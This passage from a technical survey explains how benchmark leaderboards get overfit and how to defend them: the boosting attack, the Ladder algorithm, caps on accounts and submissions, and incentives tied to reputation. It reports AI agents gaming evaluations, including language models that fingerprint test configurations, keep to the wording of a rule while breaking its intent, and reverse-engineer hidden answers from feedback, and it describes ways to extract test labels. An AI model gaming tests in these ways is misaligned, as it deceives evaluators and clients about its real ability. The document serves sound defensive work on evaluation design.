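Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves the $\sqrt{k/n}$ growth with probability at least two thirds, and they also simulated it. They generated 12,000 random labels and had the leaderboard score 4,000 of them. The final list's public score rose well above one half, but on the other 8,000 labels the list did no better than chance. The participant doesn't need to know which labels the leaderboard uses. Rounding the published scores doesn't do much to prevent the attack. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, published scores to five decimal places at the time, and the proof covers that much rounding for any test with up to ten billion questions.

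The attack also works when the participant starts from a decent model rather than coin flips, as a real participant would. Suppose the model gives confident answers to 3,000 of the 4,000 questions and does no better than chance on the other 1,000. The participant can keep the confident answers fixed, randomise the rest, and keep the lists that beat the average score. By the same formula, 400 submissions gain about 14 points on the uncertain questions, or 3.5 points on the whole test.

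### How large a safe test has to be

An organiser can defend a leaderboard by using a bigger test. How much bigger depends on whether the submissions respond to earlier scores. Let $n$ be the number of test items, which are a random sample of the data that matters, and let $k$ be the number of submissions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable gap between a displayed score and the true accuracy on new data, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance that any of the $k$ scores misses by more than that. If the participant fixes all its submissions before seeing a score, a standard inequality puts the chance of a miss at no more than $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving gives a sufficient size of

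$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of one percentage point and a 5% chance of a miss, a test needs about 18,000 items for one submission, 53,000 for a thousand, and 88,000 for a million. The required test size grows only with $\log k$, so an organiser can allow many submissions of this kind.

The inequality does not hold for a submission built from earlier scores, because that submission is not independent of the test items. If the organiser publishes plain scores, the boosting attack alone means that the number of test items $n$ must grow in proportion to the number of submissions $k$. Limiting the attack's false gain to one point over 1,000 submissions requires about 500,000 items, nearly ten times as many as for submissions fixed in advance.

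Organisers can do better by adding carefully chosen noise to the scores. Blum and Hardt cite an efficient algorithm by Dwork and colleagues whose error is of order $k^{1/5}(\log k)^{3/5}/n^{2/5}$. Setting that error to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$n \sim \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\log k)^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^{5/2}},$$

so the safe size grows with about $\sqrt{k}$. Hardt, Steinke and Ullman proved that this is close to the limit. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can give useful estimates for many more than $n^2$ adaptive submissions.

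The differences in growth are large. When $k$ rises from 100 to 10,000, the test must become about 1.6 times as large if the submissions are fixed in advance. It must become at least ten times as large if they are adaptive and the organiser uses the best efficient method, and a hundred times as large if the organiser publishes plain scores. (The $\sqrt{k}$ limit applies only when every submission gets an accurate score. The Ladder avoids it by withholding most of them.)

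### Baidu's extra accounts

The best-known breach of a submission limit happened on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark whose test server allowed two submissions a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in the five days from 15 to 19 March.

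Two hundred submissions from 30 accounts is only about seven per account over 24 weeks, so a per-account limit could easily have missed the breach. The organisers noticed irregularities on 14 May. They later told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others' and asked it to stay away from the server and the challenge for 12 months. Ren Wu, writing for the team, apologised for what he called a mistake.

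The top error rates were close. AIwire (2015) gives 4.94% for Microsoft and 4.8% for Google in February, and 4.58% for Baidu on 11 May, down from 5.98% earlier. ImageNet's organisers said the extra submissions could have helped the team by letting it pick the luckiest of many similar models, or use the test data to decide which methods to develop further.

The first advantage was probably small. The test set had 100,000 images, so an error rate near 4.7% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good models would gain 0.18 points if their errors were independent, and much less if the models were as similar as the organisers suggested. That could have accounted for part of the lead over Google but very little of the fall from 5.98%. The rest was some mixture of real progress and fitting to the test images, and the published record doesn't show how much was due to each.

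### Do AI research agents overfit?

Baidu's team took more than five months to make 200 submissions. An AI research agent, which writes code, trains models and revises them based on the results, can try that many ideas in about a day. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* tests such agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original competition. It is supposed to choose its final entry using validation data (labelled examples set aside from the training data), without ever seeing a test score.

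Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* that their agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the final entries had been chosen by test score instead of validation score. The agents had therefore often found a medal-winning solution and then submitted a different one. Some of this gap would exist even without overfitting to the validation data, because choosing by test score is itself best-of-N selection on the test, which favors lucky results as well as better models.

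*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, suggests that noise caused most of the problem. The researchers first let agents create their own validation splits and report their own scores. Performance peaked early and then declined, as in the earlier work. They then fixed the split at the start, hid the validation labels and ran the scoring outside the agents' control. Agents searched using one tenth of the labelled data, and the final choice used a separate tenth.

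With self-reported scores, the agents' average percentile rank against the human entrants was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed, hidden evaluation, it was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains from the hidden evaluation than these figures imply, 13.0 and 18.4 points.) The two setups differ in several ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of lucky splits from that of faulty or dishonest self-reporting. In one run, for example, a bug in the evaluation code produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search.

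In a second comparison, which bears more directly on adaptive reuse, solutions chosen by their search scores kept improving on the test as the search went on. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, these solutions should have got worse. Choosing by the untouched data was only marginally better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the earlier decline, though they expect that real overfitting could appear with more computing power.

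### Programs that recognise the test

The outcome can be very different when the test has only a few items and the agent can tell them apart. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up GPU programs. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new version, and the test software timed it on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. The software kept the version if the score improved, and sent the model detailed results either way. Gallego then timed the winning version on a configuration not used in the search.

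Of the 53 winning programs that ran at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations, 16, or 30%, did not keep the improvement on a new configuration. Gallego inspected all 16. Nine were tuned to the measured configurations at the expense of others, two gave wrong answers on the new configuration, and three used a strategy that suited only the measured data. For the other two, the hardware was already near its limit, leaving no room for improvement. Excluding those two, 14 of the 53 winners, or 26%, had overfit, although nobody had asked the models to cheat.

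Gallego calls the main pattern fingerprinting, because the program detects which test it is running. In one cryptographic task, the parameter $d$ was 2 in every measured configuration. Opus wrote a fast path for that value, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slower path for other values. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations, but 0.90 times as fast when $d$ was 3. The task description had forbidden building configuration values into the code. Opus complied with the wording by having the program read $d$ at run time and then branch on it.

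Searching the code for such branches would catch many of these programs but not all. Another of Opus's programs had no such branch, yet it ran at 2.10 times the original speed on the measured configurations and at 0.34 times on the new one.

The 30% figure also excludes some cases. Three of the task descriptions accidentally disclosed the new configuration, and four winning programs contained code written specifically for it and easily passed the final check. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure, and the models wrote the special code only when the configuration was disclosed. In one task, GPT-5.5's result on the new configuration fell from 2.31 times the original speed with the disclosure to 0.68 times without it.

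This small study covers one type of chip and ran only one search for each pairing of task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one of the original wins did not recur, so the exact rate means little. The mechanism is more convincing. It also fits the theory, since three test configurations are far too few to support ten rounds of detailed feedback. By Gallego's worst-case bound, an organiser would need about 67,000 configurations to guarantee that the score was accurate to within a tenth of its range.

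Hidden configurations help only if the model can't predict them. Two of Gallego's checks detected fingerprinting because they used grid sizes of 192 and 1,536, while the models had prepared for powers of two.

### The MLE-bench leaderboard dispute

MLE-bench's grading program runs on the developer's own computer, so nothing prevents a developer from feeding test scores back to the agent. In February 2026, hundredwz submitted LoongFlow, an agent that had won medals in 62.66% of attempts (*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, 2026). A commenter, AtrixTang, pointed out that LoongFlow's published code graded each candidate solution against the private test answers and used the result to guide the search. AtrixTang considered this equivalent to training on the test set and wanted a separate leaderboard for such entries.

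Another commenter, JunnHuo, replied that many teams published no code, so nobody could tell whether they had done the same. JunnHuo suggested marking entries to show whether their code was open and whether their developers had avoided test feedback. OpenAI's maintainer accepted the entry on 20 February. OpenAI then listed LoongFlow and another agent, Disarray, with a tick under "Known Leakage", a column that relied on developers to admit using leaked test labels.

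AtrixTang was right about the score. An agent that uses the test answers in its search hasn't shown that it can choose well without them, which is a large part of what MLE-bench measures. LoongFlow was only 1.3 points ahead of the next entries on that table, while Toledo and colleagues' agents would have gained 9 to 13 points just by using test scores for the final choice. The figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different agents, but they suggest that test feedback could easily decide the ranking.

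JunnHuo's objection is harder to answer, because a rule that depends on disclosure penalises the teams that disclose. The rule also leaves intermediate cases. Leeroo, an agent that stayed on the main table with no leakage marked, stopped its search as soon as the official grader awarded any medal. This uses much less information than guiding the search by the score, but it still lets the agent stop when it gets a favourable result.

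OpenAI later moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a separate table and paused new submissions on 24 April 2026. In May, warlockee (2026) submitted another agent in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, with a declaration that the agent had received no signals from the test set. Such a declaration makes the rule clear, but outsiders can't check it without the code and records of the run. OpenAI could address the problem directly by running the grader on its own servers.

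### Why ordinary reuse has done so little harm

Popular benchmarks have mostly remained useful, although given the mathematics one would expect them to have become useless years ago. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) recounts two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage, because their designers had the most feedback to exploit. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

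Blum and Hardt found the same when they examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The public scores differed from the private ones by no more than chance would explain.

Researchers have proposed several compatible reasons. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may behave like far fewer distinct ones. Tests with many possible answers per question also reveal less than yes/no tests. And people mostly choose among familiar methods, which leaves little room to encode thousands of hidden labels. The boosting attack works because its lists are independent and the attacker cares only about the score, whereas ordinary developers submit models they hope will work.

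Agents could weaken these protections. An agent that submitted once a minute would make 1,440 submissions a day, enough for the boosting attack to reach about 63% on a 4,000-question test, starting from pure guesswork. At ImageNet's old limit of two submissions a week, the same attack would take almost 14 years. Agents can also keep making tiny changes that a researcher would find tedious, and an agent told to maximise a score may not share a researcher's interest in whether the result is real.

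But speed alone doesn't produce overfitting, since agents also draw on familiar methods. Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting on eight datasets when agents received only scores, though 38 of 102 saved models overfit when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. Together with the AIRA2 and fingerprinting results, this suggests that access to the test items matters more than the number of attempts. Agents that receive a single score from thousands of hidden items have mostly behaved like human researchers so far, while those that can see the items, or recognise a handful of them, often fit the test within a few rounds.

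## Limiting what each submission reveals

The boosting attack works because the leaderboard scores every random list. An operator can withhold most of those scores and still run a useful leaderboard, which only has to show how good each participant's best entry is. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder around this idea.

### The Ladder algorithm

The operator chooses a step size $\eta$, say one percentage point, and keeps one displayed score $R$ for each participant. When submission number $t$ arrives, the algorithm runs four steps:

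1. Score the submission on the hidden test and call the result $h_t$.
2. If $h_t > R_{t-1} + \eta$, round $h_t$ to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and make that the new displayed score $R_t$.
3. Otherwise keep the old score, so $R_t = R_{t-1}$.
4. Show the participant $R_t$ and nothing else.

The first submission always gets a score because it has nothing to beat. Here are five submissions with a step of one point.

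| Submission | Hidden score | Score needed | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | any | 71% |
| 2 | 71.8% | above 72% | 71% |
| 3 | 73.1% | above 72% | 73% |
| 4 | 72.4% | above 74% | 73% |
| 5 | 73.9% | above 74% | 73% |

Submission 4 was worse than submission 3, and submission 5 was better, but the participant sees a score of 73% for both and can't tell which was better.

Leaderboard error measures how far the display strays from the truth. If $q_i$ is the accuracy that submission $i$ would have on new data, the error over $k$ submissions is

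$$\max_{t \le k}\, \Big|\, \max_{i \le t} q_i - R_t \,\Big|.$$

This definition asks only for an accurate estimate of the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size and $n$ test questions, the error is with high probability at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whatever strategy the participant follows. Halving this bound takes a test about eight times as large. But on a 4,000-question test, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises it by only 13%.

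### Why silence protects the test

A participant learns about the hidden answers only through the display. While the display stays the same, the next submission is one that the participant could have written down in advance, as its reply to hearing nothing. The displayed score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times, so a full history of the feedback only has to record which submissions raised it and to what value. Blum and Hardt count at most $2^B$ such histories, where

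$$B = \left(\frac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}.$$

With a one-point step and 1,000 submissions, $B$ is about 1,900 bits. Plain scores on a 4,000-question test can carry 12 bits each, or 12,000 bits over 1,000 submissions.

Every possible submission is therefore on a list of about $2^B$ entries that doesn't depend on the test data. The ordinary inequality for submissions fixed in advance then applies, with $2^B$ in place of $k$, and gives a sampling error of order $\sqrt{B/n}$, or roughly $\sqrt{\log k/(\eta n)}$. A smaller step $\eta$ makes the displayed score more precise but lets more information leak. The rounding error and the sampling error balance when $\eta^3$ is about $\log k / n$, which gives the cube root.

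The guarantee is too weak to be much use at ordinary test sizes. For 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, with a 5% chance of failure, Blum and Hardt's inequality allows an error of about 22 points, while the boosting attack gains only about 11 points against plain scores.

The Ladder does far better than this in practice. Blum and Hardt attacked it in their 4,000-label simulation. They combined only the random lists that had set a new record, since the other lists revealed nothing. The final score was no higher than the best score that many random lists would reach by luck. Records are rare because the $t$-th random list has only a one in $t$ chance of being the best so far. A thousand lists produce seven or eight records even without a margin, and a majority vote of so few lists gains little.

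The version they tested sets its own step size. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and requires a lead of more than one standard error. They ran it on the submission files from the Kaggle photo-quality contest, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test items. Only a few places in the top ten changed, such as the sixth and eighth entries swapping on the private ranking. Such changes mean little, since only two of the public top ten were significantly worse than the leader on the private data.

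This replay is good evidence that the Ladder would not have distorted the results. It can't show how the teams would have coped with less feedback, because they wrote the replayed submissions after seeing full scores. It was also a weak test of whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the teams had hardly overfitted.

### Attacks on the Ladder

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, exploited the automatic step size by submitting a list of half ones and half zeros, then swapping a single one with a single zero in each new submission. Two lists that differ on only two questions have a small standard error between them, so the required margin is only about $1.4/n$. If both changes are right, the score rises by $2/n$, the displayed score changes, and the participant keeps the swap. A fixed step of one percentage point would hide these gains on any test of more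 than 200 questions.

Very small tests are also vulnerable. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, simulated a medical contest with about 40 cases on the leaderboard and 1,000 measurements, none of them truly related to the outcome. Their attacker submitted one model per measurement and kept the measurement from the last submission that changed the displayed score. It then tried adding each of the others in the same way, keeping one more each round. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the displayed error had fallen to about 0.4, where 1 means no predictive skill. On fresh cases the model's error would still have been about 1.

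Chaibub Neto and colleagues responded by adding noise. Their variant displays an average over random resamplings of the leaderboard data, which blurs small changes, and it did better than the Ladder in their experiments. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) introduces the "Shaky Ladder", which adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to each score it releases. With $n$ test questions, the error then shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of one percentage point takes 100,000 questions instead of a million. Hardt also proves that no method can beat $n^{-1/3}$ if the scores it releases stay close to the actual test scores. The drawback is that an honest participant's displayed score is off by a random amount.

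Zheng questions whether such large tests are worth having, since an organiser with a million labelled examples could give them to participants as training data instead. The million is an underestimate, because Zheng's full inequality requires about 15 million for 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure. Zheng adds that the bound may be loose, since nobody has found an attack that reaches it.

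### Many accounts

All these guarantees assume one account per participant. Zheng extended the analysis to a participant with $M$ accounts, each with its own displayed score to push up. The test size that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ becomes of order

$$n \sim \frac{M \log k}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

The number of questions a Ladder needs grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, but in proportion to the number of accounts. With the Baidu team's 30 accounts on ImageNet, a Ladder would need 30 times as many questions to give the same guarantee. Without the extra questions, its error bound would be about three times as large.

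In the extreme case, a participant opens a new account for every submission. Each submission is then the first from its account, so the Ladder displays every score and the boosting attack works as well as it does on a plain leaderboard. Agents register for EinsteinArena by solving a puzzle, which Bianchi and colleagues chose to deter mass registration, but an attacker on a hidden test would need hundreds of accounts rather than millions. EinsteinArena has no hidden answers, but a board that does could not rely on a separate Ladder for each account if it registered agents this way.

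Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each team. A new account then gets a score only by clearly beating an entry already on the board. The amount of information leaked, by Zheng's way of counting, then depends on how many ranks the board shows, and opening more accounts doesn't increase it. But if the board shows only the top ten, everyone below tenth place gets no feedback, including the honest newcomers who need it most.

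Hiding the scores does not protect a test if participants can still see exact ranks. Zheng describes an attack with two accounts. The first submits a random list of answers, and the second submits the same list with one answer changed. The list that ranks higher has the right answer to that question. The lower-ranked account then copies the better list, changes another answer and checks whether it overtakes the other account. Each submission reveals the answer to about one question, so about 4,000 submissions would reveal the answers to a 4,000-question test. An operator can prevent this by showing participants with nearly equal scores as tied.

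### One bit of feedback for research agents

Revealing so little might keep honest participants from improving. Bertran and colleagues tested this with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight machine-learning tasks, including predicting incomes, recognising images and training a small language model. The agents edited training code, trained a model and submitted it. Some received a numerical score, while others received a single bit indicating whether the new model had beaten their best so far.

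The one-bit agents matched or slightly exceeded the others on separate holdout data in all eight tasks, with three runs per condition. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect from yes-or-no feedback. The agents with full scores didn't overfit either, so the experiment is evidence that limiting feedback does little harm to performance, but it doesn't show that these agents needed the limit.

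One-bit feedback also allows a much tighter guarantee. Suppose the operator fixes in advance a limit of $T$ submissions and $K$ improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the history up to improvement $j$ depends only on where the other $j-1$ fell among the remaining $T-1$ submissions. There are $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possibilities, and the score at that improvement is accurate to within

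$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta_j$ is that improvement's share of the permitted chance of failure. With $T = 50$, $K = 7$, $n = 5{,}000$ and a total chance of 5%, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, when there are 14 million possible histories. The original Ladder's inequality gives about 18 points for 50 submissions on a test of that size.

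For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues used a tighter form of the bound, which accounts for an accuracy near 94% fluctuating less than one near 50%. The resulting margins were 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The limits are awkward for a board that never closes, because the run has to end at the seventh improvement or the fiftieth submission. Allowing 1,000 submissions and 50 improvements on the same 5,000 questions would widen the bound to about 14 points, so the operator would have to bring in new questions from time to time.

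The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other access to the test data. In the stress test that produced 38 overfitted models out of 102, the agents could see the validation examples and trained on them. For some tasks, Bertran and colleagues had also shrunk the validation set, to as few as 200 images in one case, or added wrong labels. They counted a model as overfitted if its validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than its holdout result.

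A follow-up test could detect this overfitting. One agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce it using only the training data. If the new model fell more than 5% short of the original's validation result, the test flagged the original. It caught all 38 overfitted models (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 (91% specificity). In the ordinary runs, even 32-token summaries were enough to reproduce 38 of 41 results. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the test would catch subtler overfitting, because training on the evaluation data is about as blatant as overfitting gets. A false gain of two or three percent would fall below the threshold. The operator also needs the first agent's code and working notes, which few leaderboards collect.

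Detailed feedback can reveal much more about the hidden answers than a single score. During its development, *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, gave agents the size of their error on each hidden case. In a fluid-flow task, one agent used these errors to set up equations and solved for the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. The developers revised or dropped the affected tasks, reduced or pooled the feedback, and added submission limits and waiting times.

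Even pass/fail feedback reveals too much when a question has only a few possible answers. *OmicsBench* (2026), a bioinformatics benchmark, tells agents whether an answer passed and allows three attempts. On multiple-choice subtasks, the agents tended to guess their way through the options, so *OmicsBench* excludes those subtasks from its analysis of retries.

### Several ways to be best

The Ladder releases few results because new records are rare, which depends on having a single ranking. Suppose a board reports coding and writing separately and lets users choose how to weight them. Agent A scores 90 on coding and 10 on writing, agent B scores 60 on both, and agent C scores 10 on coding and 90 on writing. With equal weights, B beats A by 60 to 50. For a user who cares only about writing, C beats B by 90 to 60. Each agent is the best so far under some weighting when it arrives, so the board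 has to release all three results. A board that ranked them by their plain average would not have needed to release C's score.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out what this costs. They define the frontier capacity as the greatest number of entries that can arrive one after another, each beating all the earlier ones by a set margin under some permitted weighting. When users may choose any weights, this number grows exponentially with the number of criteria $d$. The test size needed for a fixed accuracy goes through what they call a phase transition:

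$$n \sim \begin{cases} \log k & \text{for any fixed } d,\\ \sqrt{k} & \text{once } d \text{ exceeds a constant times } \log k. \end{cases}$$

Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by 32. The natural logarithm of a million is only 14, so a board with a few dozen criteria might already need a test that grows with $\sqrt{k}$, though the theorem doesn't give the constant. Naming the winner without any scores doesn't avoid this growth. Restricting users to one criterion at a time helps, because the number of criteria must then be about as large as $k$ before the test has to grow with $\sqrt{k}$.

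The Frontier Ladder adapts the original algorithm to several criteria. It keeps a set of released results and checks whether a new entry beats all of them by a margin under at least one permitted weighting. If so, it adds a noisy version of the entry's scores to the set. Otherwise, it releases nothing new. It has to check every permitted weighting because an entry that is useless to the current user may be the best one for the next.

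Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random "routers", programs that send each question to one of two good language models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote into a final router. When feedback covered several criteria, the attacker saw a router's scores unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When feedback was a single score, the attacker saw it only if it set a new record. A false winner was a router that ranked first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on new ones.

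| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Score gap in points, several criteria | Score gap in points, single score | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61% |
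| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95% | 49% |

Each gap is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between the best displayed score and the best score on new questions. The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite, where the board released the scores of nearly 13,000 random routers per trial on average with ten criteria, but almost never released any with a single score.

Even with a single score, a board that shows only records, without requiring a margin, produced a false winner about half the time. Requiring a lead of half a point on HELM Capabilities cut the rate from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with several criteria. Larger margins cut the rate further but began to hide real improvements. Allouah and Duchi tested the margin without the noise that the full Frontier Ladder adds.

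The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. No human team would submit that many by hand, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. An agent submitting once a minute would need 23 days to make 32,768 submissions, but at three a day it would need 30 years.

### Simpler limits and what they cost

Submission caps are therefore a strong defence against this kind of attack, as long as participants can't evade them by using multiple accounts. On a leaderboard that never closes, though, a daily cap slows submissions without limiting their total. Caps also most restrict honest participants who have many ideas to test or bugs to find. Chaibub Neto and colleagues object that caps defeat the purpose of a leaderboard by stopping people from refining their models.

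A cap on submissions can be made less restrictive by limiting each kind of feedback separately. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) describes a game-playing competition in which each agent gets 16 full evaluations against all opponents and 128 small matches. In the small matches, the agent can choose its opponent and study the replay, so it can look for mistakes without using up its full evaluations. However, the highest rating from the full evaluations counts, so luck alone could still add about 1.8 standard deviations if the 16 versions were equally good and their errors independent.

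Rounding has to be coarse to be effective. Blum and Hardt prove that the boosting attack works even with rounding errors of up to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 points on a 4,000-question test. Rounding more coarsely than that leaves many participants tied and hides a one-point gain. Rounding works better when combined with showing only the best score so far. Zheng notes that the two rules together amount to a Ladder, because rounding already imposes the minimum improvement that a Ladder requires.

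Delaying results does not prevent the boosting attack, because the attack adapts only once. A participant can submit all the random lists in one batch, wait a month for the scores and then submit the majority vote. Delay helps more if the operator scores each batch on a fresh part of the hidden data. With $r$ batches, each part has $n/r$ questions and the error is of order $\sqrt{r \log k / n}$. The drawbacks for participants are noisier scores and long waits. The waits are a particular nuisance for an agent that could otherwise fix a bug within minutes.

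A minimum improvement rule can be fairly harmless if the operator chooses the threshold carefully. On EinsteinArena, Bianchi and colleagues set a threshold for each problem, low enough to reward gradual progress and high enough to ignore trivial changes and rounding differences between computers. It applies only to taking first place, so an agent's smaller improvements still count toward its own best score. A uniform threshold would have been a mistake there. Agents improved the record on one problem from 0.380876 to 0.380871, a real mathematical advance that would be too small to show on most leaderboards.

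On a hidden test, the threshold also has to cover false gains, and the operator may not know how large they can get. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes testing this by experiment. Students get equal numbers of queries, see only coarse totals, and earn credit only above a published threshold. Before settling on the threshold, the teachers let an AI system attack the assignment with the same feedback. If the system can beat the threshold by exploiting that feedback, they raise the threshold or restrict the feedback further. The weakness is that a student whose honest work falls just short gets no credit for it.

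A final test on data that nobody has had feedback on protects the final ranking without restricting feedback during the contest, but it leaves less data for the public scores. In the photo-quality contest, the public board used 3,600 of 12,000 test items, which made its scores about 1.8 times as noisy as scores on the full set would have been. Participants also don't learn where they really stand until the end. On a board that never closes, the operator has to choose when to use the reserved data, and once participants see those results, they can start fitting to that data too.

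## Building up an average and then lowering effort

Hidden questions and limited feedback help keep scores accurate, but a participant can profit even when every score is accurate. An agent can earn a good average through careful work, then switch to a cheaper model or skip its checks. Clients will keep paying based on the old average until enough new results have lowered it.

### Why a long record weakens the incentive

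The incentive to lower effort is strongest when the score is a lifetime mean. *Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management* (Fan, Tan and Whinston, 2005) works out when lowering effort is profitable for a seller who repeatedly offers the same item to different buyers. Each buyer pays $Rv$, where $v$ is the item's value to them and $R$ is the seller's average rating so far. An honest sale earns a rating of 1, while a shoddy one earns −1 but saves the seller $c$. The seller prefers money sooner, so a dollar earned one sale later is worth $\beta$ dollars today.

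A bad rating at sale $t$ lowers the average by $2/t$ at the next sale, by $2/(t+1)$ at the one after, and so on. Cheating therefore pays when

$$c > 2v\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{\beta^{\,n+1}}{t+n}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the record grows, while the saving stays the same, so the seller eventually starts cheating. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $c = 0.7v$, taken from one of Fan and colleagues' numerical examples, the seller does best to be honest for the first 39 sales and cheat from the 40th.

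A running total of ratings, which eBay used at the time, has a similar flaw. Fan and colleagues prove that a seller with a high enough total gains by cheating at least once, although showing buyers the number of negative ratings limits how often the seller can do so.

Fixed windows and exponential moving averages avoid this particular problem because a new score always gets the same weight, however long the record is.

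### A window and a moving average compared

A fixed window of $T = 50$ tasks can be compared fairly with an exponential moving average with $\alpha = 2/(T+1) \approx 0.039$. Under both rules, the scores behind the displayed number are 24.5 tasks old on average, and luck makes that number vary by the same amount.

Suppose an agent fails one task, scoring 0 instead of 1. The window score drops by 0.02, stays down for exactly 50 tasks and then recovers all at once. The moving average drops by 0.039 immediately, and the effect halves about every 17 tasks. The failure therefore lowers the moving average more than the window score for the first 17 tasks, and less for the next 33. After that, it no longer affects the window score but still slightly lowers the moving average.

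The total penalty is the same. Both rules have the form

$$S_n = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} w_k\, x_{n-k}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} w_k = 1,$$

with $w_k = 1/T$ for the latest $T$ scores under the window and $w_k = \alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ under the moving average. Lowering one score by 1 lowers the number displayed $k$ tasks later by $w_k$. Adding up the reductions gives

$$\underbrace{50 \times 0.02}_{\text{window}} = 1, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\alpha(1-\alpha)^k = \frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)}}_{\text{moving average}} = 1.$$

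If the agent's pay is proportional to its score, and every later task would pay a dollar at a perfect score, one failure costs the agent a dollar in the long run under either rule, no matter when it fails.

A participant gains from timing its effort only if it cares less about later tasks, some tasks are worth more than others, or it can choose how many tasks it does. Rewards that jump at a threshold, such as a bonus for ending the month above 0.95, also make some failures reduce the reward more than others.

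Discounting favours the moving average because more of its penalty comes early. The table shows what the total penalty of 1 is worth to a participant that discounts each later task by a fixed percentage.

| Discount per task | Fixed window | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.29 |

In Fan and colleagues' model, with a 5% discount, a seller stays honest as long as cheating saves less than 70% of the item's value under the window, or less than 85% under the moving average. The difference matters less for an agent that completes a hundred tasks a day, since ordinary impatience hardly affects what it will earn by next week. But a developer who plans to retire the agent soon has much the same incentives as an impatient seller, because part of the penalty will come after the agent is retired.

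### Saving careless work for expensive tasks

Both rules fail when the stakes vary. Suppose most tasks pay a dollar at a perfect score, and careless work saves 40% of a task's price but always fails. Careless work on a one-dollar task saves the agent 40 cents but costs it a dollar in later pay. Careless work on a ten-dollar task saves four dollars and still costs only about a dollar, because the penalty depends on the price of the later tasks. An agent that is careful on cheap tasks and careless on expensive ones can keep a score of 0.98 while failing the clients with the most to lose.

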